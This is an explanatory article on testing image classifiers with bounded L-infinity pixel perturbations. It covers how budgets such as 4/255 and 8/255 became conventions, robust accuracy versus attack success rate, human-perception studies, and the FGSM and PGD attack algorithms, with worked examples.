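# Testing image classifiers with small, bounded pixel changes: L-infinity budgets and patch-style perturbations

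## What the test asks of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. People usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy does not show how well the classifier labels images that differ from the test images by an amount too small to notice.

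To test a classifier with small, bounded pixel changes, the tester takes a test image, limits how far any colour value may move (usually to a few steps on a scale of 255), and searches within that limit for a change that makes the classifier get the label wrong. An image altered on purpose like this is an adversarial example. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of four attacks, when each colour value could move by up to 8 steps out of 255.

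Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would turn a correct label into a wrong one, and found a tiny change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

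### From picture to numbers

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. According to the lecture notes for Western Washington University's *CSCI 476 / 576*, ordinary files such as JPEG and PNG store each number in 8 bits, which allows whole numbers from 0 to 255. One step on this scale is an intensity level. A picture has height × width × 3 of these numbers, or 150,528 at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size.

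Software usually divides pixel values by 255 before the network receives them, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 and one intensity level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039. A change of 4 levels is then 4/255, or about 0.0157. The same decimal can represent a different pixel change in another model, because some models rescale their inputs differently. In GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, an input change of 0.007 corresponds to one intensity level.

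The network produces a number called a logit for each possible label and predicts the label with the largest logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. It preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted label.

Training uses a loss, which measures how badly an output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed images. In the test, the tester keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would respond to changes in the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives a slope for each of the 150,528 values, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that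 value rises. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

### Measuring the size of a change

If x is the image and δ is the change, the altered image is x + δ. The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign, which is the most that any colour value changes. The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the tester allows. At a budget of 4/255, all 150,528 colour values in the image may change at once, each by up to four levels in either direction.

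The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest change little. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. If every pixel in a four-pixel grey image changes by 4 levels, the change measures 4 levels in L-infinity, 8 levels in L2 and 4 pixels in L0. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three norms and regarded none as a perfect measure of what people notice.

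### When an image counts as robust

Let y be the correct label of image x, and let f(x)_c be the logit that the classifier gives to class c. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial perturbation as a δ in the allowed set for which the largest logit of f(x + δ) belongs to a class other than y. For an L-infinity test, the allowed set is every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The image is robust only if no δ in that set is successful, and robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the set includes δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged.

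The test makes sense only if the allowed changes are too small to alter the true label, which is why the budget is usually 4/255 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. If changing each pixel by at most four levels could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a changed label would not be an error.

One successful δ proves that an image is not robust, but a failed search does not prove that no such δ exists. With a budget of 4 levels, each value has up to nine possible settings, so a 224 by 224 colour image has up to 9^150,528 variants, a number with more than 143,000 digits. That is too many to try, and there is no general shortcut, because the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Testers instead run an attack, a procedure that searches for a successful δ, and count the images on which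 the attack fails. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower it. Proof methods give certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every error within the budget. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy and is often well below the true value.

Some papers report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and the two are easy to mix up. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compute accuracy over all the test images. They compute the success rate of an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, only over the images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and 200 of those are still labelled correctly after the attack. Clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 20%, while the attack success rate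 is 600 out of 800, or 75%.

### What the tester may look at

In a white-box test, the tester may use everything inside the model, especially its gradients. RobustBench uses this setting for its scores. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's outputs. Some systems return a probability for every class, while others return only the final label. Dong and colleagues treat these as separate settings and cap the number of queries in both.

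A tester without access to a model's gradients can also train a surrogate model on similar data, use the surrogate's gradients to find adversarial examples for it, and try those examples on the model under study. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown why this can work. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then computed changes against the first network and scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1, about 26 levels. The altered digits caused errors 43% of the time in the second network, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Keeping a model's weights secret is thus weak protection, and Carlini and Wagner give this as a reason for assuming full access. Another reason is that robust accuracy is defined by whether an error exists, and a tester who can see more has a better chance of finding it.

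### Why tiny changes can be enough

The 2013 discovery came without a convincing explanation. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable points that nonetheless lie close to nearly every image, much as there is a fraction close to every real number. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A classifier adds up a very large number of weighted inputs, so slight changes to each input add up if they all push the total in the harmful direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, a change of size ε per input moves the total by εmn, which can be large even for a small, fixed ε because n can be enormous.

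A grey image of four pixels and a linear classifier are enough to show the mechanism. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias to get a score. A positive score gives label A, which is correct here, and a negative score gives label B.

| | Value | Weight per level | Contribution | Value after worst 4-level change | New contribution |
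|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 120 | +0.05 | +6.00 | 116 | +5.80 |
| Pixel 2 | 60 | −0.03 | −1.80 | 64 | −1.92 |
| Pixel 3 | 200 | +0.02 | +4.00 | 196 | +3.92 |
| Pixel 4 | 30 | −0.04 | −1.20 | 34 | −1.36 |
| Bias | | | −6.70 | | −6.70 |
| Score | | | **+0.30** | | **−0.26** |

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is just the list of weights. Raising pixel 1 by one level adds 0.05 to the score regardless of the other pixels' values. The worst change can therefore be found without a search. It lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full budget. Each level of this change lowers the score by 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.14. A budget of 4 levels lowers the score by 0.56, from 0.30 to −0.26, which is an error. A budget of 2 levels lowers it by 0.28, to +0.02, which is still correct. Since no other change within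 2 levels lowers the score more, this one calculation proves that all 625 whole-level variants of the image within that budget keep their label. The score reaches zero at 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1 levels, so the smallest whole-level budget that causes an error is 3.

Random changes of the same size have less effect. If each pixel is equally likely to go up or down by 4 levels, only 3 of the 16 possible outcomes produce an error. The root-mean-square change in the score over the 16 outcomes is 0.29, about half the 0.56 that the aligned change produces.

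### From four values to 150,528

With four inputs, an aligned change moves the score about twice as far as random noise does, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 input values. If a linear classifier's weights all have the same size w, an aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × ε × w. Under random plus-or-minus noise, most of the movements cancel, and the score typically moves by only √150,528 × ε × w, or 388 × ε × w. The aligned change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far. To match an aligned change of one level, noise would have to change every value by 388 levels, but values only range from 0 to 255. Unequal weights reduce the factor somewhat, to about 310 if they follow a bell curve centred on zero.

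Real networks show a similar gap. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured changes in L2 and proved that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the worst-case change to alter the label. They extended the result to networks whose boundaries between classes curve only slightly, and put the factor at about 400 for ImageNet pictures. They also studied mostly random changes, where the tester can optimise only within a randomly chosen 1% of the directions. In theory, the smallest change that alters the label is then 10 times as large as it would be without the restriction. The measured average on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, was within about 4% of that prediction. A fairly small change can therefore alter the label even when the tester has little control over it.

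Adding random noise to the test images is no substitute for a worst-case search. In the 2013 MNIST experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole intensity scale, made digits hardly readable, but a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of 0.063, or 16 intensity levels, reduced accuracy to zero.

In a neural network, the gradient of the loss plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. To a first approximation, a change within the budget can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign achieves this maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to change GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph with a step of one intensity level. The method is exact for a linear model. When they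 applied it to a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a budget of 0.25, or about 64 levels, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is far larger than is usual for photographs, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

The formula εmn overstates how quickly the damage grows with image size, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, in proportion to 1/√d for d inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) took this into account in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and proved that, before training, the damage grows with √d in many common network designs. To test whether training changes this, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size.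 The slopes still grew with √d, while clean accuracy stayed the same. In a linear model with weights of this size, the effect of random noise does not grow with the image, so the ratio of adversarial damage to the effect of noise is still √d.

### Training on the worst case

If a tester can find damaging changes, a developer can train on them. This is adversarial training: perturb the training images so as to raise the model's loss, then adjust the weights to bring the loss on those images back down. A model trained only on ordinary images is, by contrast, a standardly trained model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula,

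min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, S for the set of allowed changes, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the tester's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. In practice an attack stands in for the inner maximum, so the resistance that a model learns depends on how good that attack is.

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical by using their one-step method as the attack. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.25, a standardly trained network mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial examples, and an adversarially trained one mislabelled 17.9%. Training on random noise hardly helped. Noise of plus or minus the full budget on every pixel left the error rate at 86.2%, and noise drawn uniformly from within the budget left it at 90.4%. The improvement to 17.9% is real, but it probably overstates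 the network's robustness, because the test used the same one-step method as the training, and a stronger search might have found more errors.

### What the linear picture leaves out

Unlike a weighted sum, a real network has slopes that change with the pixels, so the slopes backpropagation computes at one image hold only there. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the straight-line estimate still accounted for most of the vulnerability of small CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one level. The estimate fits less well as budgets grow. Mądry and colleagues searched from many starting points and found that as the allowed size increased, the damaging changes lined up less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it. A single step can therefore miss errors that a search in many small steps, with a fresh gradient each time,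 would find.

This arithmetic also leaves out the limits of the pixel scale. A value of 255 cannot go up and a value of 0 cannot go down, so part of the aligned change is unavailable in a picture with a lot of pure white or black. With a thousand labels, there is also no single score to push below zero. Each wrong label has its own best direction, and the easiest label to reach may not be the one with the second-highest score on the clean image.

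A classifier with many inputs need not be vulnerable to small changes. In the experiments with enlarged images, strong enough adversarial training weakened and eventually broke the link between image size and vulnerability, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle hold its output constant around each training image and still give different answers elsewhere. The linear argument explains why small changes suffice once the slopes are large, but not why ordinary training leaves them so large, which is only partly due to the size of the starting weights.

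Salvatore and colleagues offer a rival account, based on geometry. They estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The same method gave about 10 for natural photographs of the class. If the "cat" region nearly fills the space of images, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, as this account predicts. But the argument that high dimension makes a network fragile relies on a simplified model in which the regions are ellipsoids. The correlation could also arise because adversarial training shrinks the regions as a by-product.

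## Choosing the size limit in whole intensity levels

The score depends heavily on the budget the tester chooses. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) gives ImageNet results for one network design, ResNet-50, after an established form of adversarial training at three budgets. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. After 50 steps, robust accuracy was 48.3% at 2 levels, 33.1% at 4 and 12.9% at 8. Clean accuracy, measured on ordinary pictures, also fell as the training budget grew, from 68.4% to 63.4% and then 52.1%.

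### Why the budget is a fraction of 255

An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so a colour value of 120 can become 121 or 122, but not 120.5. When a budget is written as a fraction of 255, the numerator is the number of levels a value may move up or down. A budget of n levels allows each colour value up to 2n + 1 settings, including the original. At 4/255, a value of 120 has nine possible settings, from 116 to 124. A value of 0 has only five, because it cannot go lower.

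| Budget | On a 0 to 1 scale | Settings per colour value | Signal-to-noise ratio if every value moves by the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | 3 | 48.1 dB |
| 2/255 | 0.0078 | 5 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 9 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 17 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 33 | 24.0 dB |

The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard engineering measure of how much an image differs from its original. It compares the full range of the scale with the root-mean-square change. A higher ratio means a smaller change. If every value changes by exactly n levels, the ratio is 20 × log10(255/n) decibels.

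Doubling the budget from one run to the next covers a wide range in a few runs. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) does this with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. A budget of 3 or 5 levels would be just as valid, because the file format gives no reason to prefer powers of two.

Training can use a budget smaller than one intensity level. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) studies ImageNet networks trained with a budget of 0.5/255, alongside others trained at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. A network receives pixel values as decimals, so its input can change by half a level. Two 8-bit files cannot differ by that little because they store only whole levels.

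It is also easy to mistake the scale of a decimal budget. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that the standard software for the MobileNet network rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1 before they reach the model, so an epsilon of 1 allows changes of up to about 128 intensity levels. They added a rescaling layer to every model that lacked one, so that a budget of 1 meant one level for all of them. Stating the budget in whole levels of the stored image avoids the problem.

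### Where the usual numbers come from

A budget of one intensity level is the smallest in common use and has the clearest justification. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.007 on GoogLeNet to represent one level, the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. (One level is 0.0078 on a scale from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be 1.8 levels.) They argued that it makes no sense for a classifier to react to differences smaller than one level, because 8-bit storage discards them. Strictly, this argument covers only changes smaller than one level. It doesn't cover a change of exactly one level, which survives storage, or the larger budgets of 4 and 8 levels.

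They also justified their budget of 0.25 on MNIST by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. Mądry and colleagues later used 0.3 on MNIST and pointed out that any such budget must stay within half the scale. Beyond that, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess.

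In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels, but their main text does not derive that number. They say that the allowed changes should capture "perceptual similarity", and they leave better measures of it to future research. Their network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Croce and colleagues note that researchers then commonly tested new attacks on the models that Mądry's group had made public. This gave other researchers a good reason to keep the budget at 8, since it made results comparable, but any other shared budget would have done so equally well.

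Work on ImageNet began with a larger budget. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) wrote budgets as whole levels and attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images at budgets from 2 to 128. A single gradient step of 2 levels halved its accuracy. With this method, accuracy then stayed roughly flat up to 32 levels and fell towards zero at 128, by which point people could not recognise the pictures either. They capped the budget at 16 for the rest of their experiments, in which they printed the altered pictures and photographed them with a phone. They judged from looking at the pictures that changes within this cap are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)".

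Within three years, the cap of 16/255 had become the norm on ImageNet, according to *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), which objects to it. The paper's example is the first image of the validation set, a bobsled on a white background. At 16 levels, an attack on an adversarially robust model erased the curb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. The paper offers this as a hypothesis supported by one picture, not as a measurement, but one picture is enough to refute a claim that 16 levels never matter.

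*Adversarial Training for Free!* (April 2019) was an early paper to use 4/255 as a main budget on ImageNet, though it may not have been the first. It reports results for ResNet-50 networks trained at several budgets. One trained at 4 levels scored 60.2% on clean images and 31.8% after 100 steps of PGD. The paper also notes that robust models are hard to train when the budget is large, but this difficulty reflects the training methods of 2019, not what a person can see.

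The 4/255 limit then spread as later papers copied it from earlier ones. In November 2019, *When NAS Meets Robustness* adopted the April paper's settings, including 4/255. It also writes the budget as 0.015, which is 3.8 levels and, taken literally, allows changes of only three whole levels. In December 2019, Dong and colleagues still used the older standard of 16/255 to compare attack strength on ImageNet. A year later, Croce and colleagues set 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in RobustBench. They relied on thresholds "established in the literature", on the understanding that changes of that size do not alter the true label.

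So the limits of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 16 or 4 on ImageNet are conventions. The difference in image size doesn't explain why ImageNet now has half the budget of CIFAR-10. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many colour values, and the damage from an aligned change grows roughly with the square root of the number of values, so it is about 7 times as large on ImageNet. Cancelling this effect would require reducing the budget from 8 levels on CIFAR-10 to about 1 on ImageNet.

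### What "imperceptible" can mean

The signal-to-noise ratio can't show whether changes of these sizes are imperceptible, as papers often call them, because it ignores how the change is arranged. For example, three different ways of changing every colour value by 4 levels all give a ratio of 36.1 dB. Raising every value makes the picture very slightly brighter. Moving each value up or down at random adds a fine grain. If the same ups and downs are arranged into letters, a viewer may be able to read them.

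Where the change falls matters as much. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels may be identical, and after a change of up to 4 levels either way they can differ by 8. In grass, where neighbours already differ by 30 or 40 levels, another 8 is hard to see. Vision scientists use the term masking for this effect, in which a strong pattern makes a weak one of similar scale harder to notice. The faint shapes in the bobsled picture showed up on the white background, which is consistent with masking. A budget that limits every pixel equally ignores these differences, so the same 4 levels can be invisible in one photograph and show as speckle in another. Viewing conditions also matter. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people usually see them enlarged on modern screens, with each pixel a visible block.

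People can also respond to a change without being able to point to it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even though neither did. People picked the version that had been pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 levels. Nobody in such an experiment mistakes a vase for a cat, so the finding does not show that 2 levels alter the true label, but it is evidence that changes this small can affect human vision as well as machines.

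The pixel changes can be visible as long as the correct label stays the same. For example, a viewer may notice grain all over a photograph of a cat and still have no doubt that it shows a cat.

### Budgets that change the correct answer

When the budget is too large, a change within it can alter the image's correct label, and the score then rewards the wrong behaviour. The test counts a classifier as fooled if it correctly switches to the new label, and as robust if it keeps the old one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the second case an invariance adversarial example, meaning a bounded change that alters the true label but not the model's output.

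Co and colleagues showed in 2018 that a change of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print, and "shower curtain" is a valid ImageNet label. Random noise of the same size means nothing to a viewer. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues found that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers. Other researchers used 32/255 to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another, while two groups were training models to resist every change of that same size. These results cast doubt on limits of 16 levels on ImageNet and 25 on CIFAR-10, but they do not show that limits of 4 and 8 are safe.

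Tramèr and colleagues ran their own experiment on MNIST, the only dataset on which models then resisted large changes. For each test digit, a program searched for a similar digit of another class, shifted or rotated it to fit, and moved the original as far towards it as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of digits, half altered and half untouched. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers gave the digit the same new label. At a budget of 0.3, or 76 whole levels, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the handmade changes on 26%. At 0.4, or 102 levels, the success rates were 37% and 88%.

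The next test used a model with a mathematical proof that its accuracy was at least 87% under changes of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people chose only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it matched people's label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the accuracy figure assumes that a change of 102 levels leaves the digit the same, which these results contradict. Training with a smaller limit did not remove the problem entirely, since even models trained to resist changes below 0.1, about 25 levels, did worse on these digits than an undefended model.

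An ideal distance measure would always place pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. No formula will therefore supply the right budget for a real dataset, so someone has to look at the altered pictures.

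### One budget or a whole curve

Any single budget is partly arbitrary, so several authors recommend reporting accuracy at many. Suppose the smallest changes that cause errors in five images are 0 (already wrong), 1, 3, 3 and 9 levels. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 0, 60% at 1 and 2, 20% from 3 to 8, and zero from 9 on. Plotting these accuracies against the budget gives the robustness curve. A minimum-norm attack, which searches directly for the smallest change that causes an error, can trace the whole curve in one run. Like a single score, the measured curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

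Awad and colleagues publish such curves in figures. They gave 36 network designs adversarial training on ImageNet at a budget of 2 levels, then attacked each with 20 steps of PGD on 50,000 validation images. Three of the networks show how much one budget can hide (robust accuracy in %, December 2025):

| Network | Clean | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
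| ViT-Large/16 | 72.4 | 54.7 | 36.6 | 22.2 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| NASNetLarge | 63.5 | 50.9 | 38.3 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 12.8 |
| ResNet50 | 60.6 | 45.3 | 31.5 | 20.6 | 13.2 | 8.2 |

ViT-Large/16 has the highest clean accuracy of all 36 models. It still leads NASNetLarge at 1 level but trails it from 2 levels on, and by 4 levels it has also fallen behind ResNet50, whose clean accuracy is almost 12 points lower. Its rank among the three therefore drops from first at 1/255 to last at 4/255. These results come from a single attack, and a stronger one could change the limits at which the models switch places.

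In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for using curves. In July 2026 they tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models with sets of minimum-norm attacks. When they ranked the ImageNet models by AutoAttack at ten L-infinity budgets, every model moved by at least two places. One model led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4 levels but fell behind it at a larger budget. To avoid having to pick a budget, they propose ranking models by the area under the curve, compared with the best that any model in the pool achieves on each image.

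The area still depends on a choice of size limit, though. It covers budgets up to the one at which even the best model for each image has failed, and it weights every level equally, including any at which the picture no longer shows what its label says. In 2019, Dong and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 an adversarial training method called TRADES beat the method of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.05, about 13 levels, but lost to it at 0.15, about 38. Since changes of 25 levels can already fool people on CIFAR-10, the reversal at 38 is a weak reason to prefer the older method.

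A fixed budget also has a practical advantage, because AutoAttack was still slightly stronger than the new attack sets at the standard L-infinity budgets, by an average of 0.2 percentage points over the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back for checking. A sensible report therefore gives the curve up to a defensible limit and adds a carefully measured AutoAttack score at one marked point on it.

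### Choosing a budget for a new kind of image

Researchers still borrow budgets from earlier work. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied 4/255 to five sets of medical images, including CT slices and tissue samples at 32 by 32 pixels, because that budget is "commonly used" for image data. They cite RobustBench, which took the budget from papers on everyday photographs, such as those of dogs and fire trucks. They write that the altered images would look unchanged to a radiologist. That is a reasonable guess at 4 levels, but a tester who wants stronger evidence can proceed as follows.

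1. Work out what one level stands for. Suppose a CT picture squeezes 400 units of tissue density into the 0 to 255 scale. One level is then about 1.6 units and 4 levels about 6.3, which a specialist can compare with the differences that matter for a diagnosis. If the original has more than 8 bits, decide which version of the file the budget applies to.

2. Write down what the limit is for. To compare a model with published scores, include the published budget, whatever its origin. To study a person who tampers with files, remember that nothing holds that person to 4 levels, and look for the largest budget at which the correct label is still safe.

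3. Rule out impossible budgets by arithmetic. If two images with different labels differ by at most 2n levels in every colour value, some picture lies within n levels of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Such a pair cannot be robust at a budget of n. Passing this check proves little, because a change can alter what a picture shows without turning it into another picture in the dataset.

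4. Have people relabel altered images. Attack an adversarially trained model at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, since changes made against such models are the likeliest to carry meaning, as the bobsled picture suggests. Mix in untouched images, add some alterations made by hand, and give them all to the people who would normally do the labelling. The limit is the largest budget at which they agree with the original labels as often as they do on untouched images.

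5. Test visibility separately, and only if the report will claim it. Show originals and altered copies side by side, include pictures with flat areas, and use the zoom and contrast of real work. A radiologist who stretches the contrast fourfold turns a difference of 4 levels into one of 16.

6. Fix the main budget before looking at any scores, then report the curve from 0 up to the limit, with the dataset, the attack and the date. Small budgets deserve as much care as large ones. In the medical study, AutoAttack at 4 levels cut every standardly trained model to 0.04% or less, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74%. Only a test at 1, 2 or 3 levels could show whether some of the standardly trained models are less fragile than others.

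## Finding the worst change with gradients

Once the budget is fixed, the tester has to find the change within it that raises the loss the most. The gradient of the loss shifts as the image changes, so gradient attacks differ mainly in how often they recompute the gradient and how far they move the pixels each time.

### One step with the sign of the gradient

The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). As a formula, it is

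x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each slope by +1, −1 or 0.

The sign step ignores the sizes of the slopes because the L-infinity limit applies to each colour value separately. Using the full allowance on one value doesn't reduce the allowance for the others, so even a value with a tiny positive slope should rise by the full budget. In the four-pixel example, the sign step at 4 levels lowers the score by 0.56. A change proportional to the slopes, scaled so that its largest entry is 4 levels, moves the pixels by 4, 2.4, 1.6 and 3.2 levels and lowers the score by only 0.43. Under an L2 limit, the values share one allowance, so the proportional change is better.

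FGSM needs only one backward pass per image, so it is useful for a quick check, but it can miss errors that an attack with several steps would find. It is especially misleading on a network trained on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues found that when the budget was large, these networks overfit to the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and had no robustness against attacks with more steps.

### Smaller steps, and clipping

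Kurakin and colleagues applied the sign step repeatedly, with fresh slopes each time. Their basic iterative method moves each colour value by one intensity level per step and then clips the result:

X₀ = X, Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ Xₙ + 1 · sign(∇ L(Xₙ, y)) }

Clip{X′} = min{ 255, X + ε, max{ 0, X − ε, X′ } }

The clipping formula enforces both the budget and the pixel scale. For a colour value of 253, a budget of 4 alone would allow values from 249 to 257, but the scale stops at 255. The value can therefore fall by 4 levels but rise by only 2.

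The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at a budget of 4 levels, 10 at 8 and 20 at 16. This rule of thumb gives a pixel value enough steps to reach the edge of the budget, with a few to spare, while keeping the computation manageable for 50,000 images. On Inception v3, the iterative method caused more errors than the single step at budgets below 48 levels. Above that, a larger budget did not make the iterative method more effective.

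They also built a targeted version, which steers the image towards a chosen label by taking steps that lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. They chose the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. Because ImageNet has a thousand classes, some of them very similar, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, while the targeted version produces mistakes such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

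### Projected gradient descent

The form of PGD that Mądry and colleagues made standard adds a random starting point and lets the user choose the step size α and the number of steps N. With pixel values in levels, the algorithm is as follows.

```
low  = max(0,   x - budget)        # one pair of limits
high = min(255, x + budget)        # for each colour value

z = x + random number between -budget and +budget
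z = clip(z, low, high)
repeat N times:
    g = gradient of the loss at z
    z = z + alpha * sign(g)
    z = clip(z, low, high)
    if the model mislabels z: record a success and stop
```

Projection moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, the set is a box with its own range for each colour value, so projection clips each value to its range. A tester can clip to the budget and to the 0 to 255 scale in either order and get the same image.

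The table shows one colour value over six steps of size 2, using invented slopes. The original value is 253 and the budget is 4 levels, so the allowed range is 249 to 255.

| Step | Value before | Slope | After the step | After clipping | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 253 | | 254.4 | 254.4 | +1.4 |
| 1 | 254.4 | +0.020 | 256.4 | 255 | +2 |
| 2 | 255 | +0.003 | 257 | 255 | +2 |
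| 3 | 255 | −0.011 | 253 | 253 | 0 |
| 4 | 253 | −0.040 | 251 | 251 | −2 |
| 5 | 251 | −0.026 | 249 | 249 | −4 |
| 6 | 249 | −0.031 | 247 | 249 | −4 |

The slope changes sign at step 3 because the other 150,527 values have also been changing, and the best direction for this one depends on them. If the slope at the original image was positive, FGSM would have raised the value to 255, the wrong end of its range, and left it there. The search uses decimal values, as the random start shows, and they become whole levels again only when the tester saves the image.

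With a CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels, taking 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. Seven steps can move a pixel value at most 14 levels, but the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. Accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

They also tested whether better starting points would lead to much worse changes. For five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at peaks far apart in the box, but the loss was very similar at each peak. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, and they called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* still described PGD as the standard benchmark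 attack in 2025.

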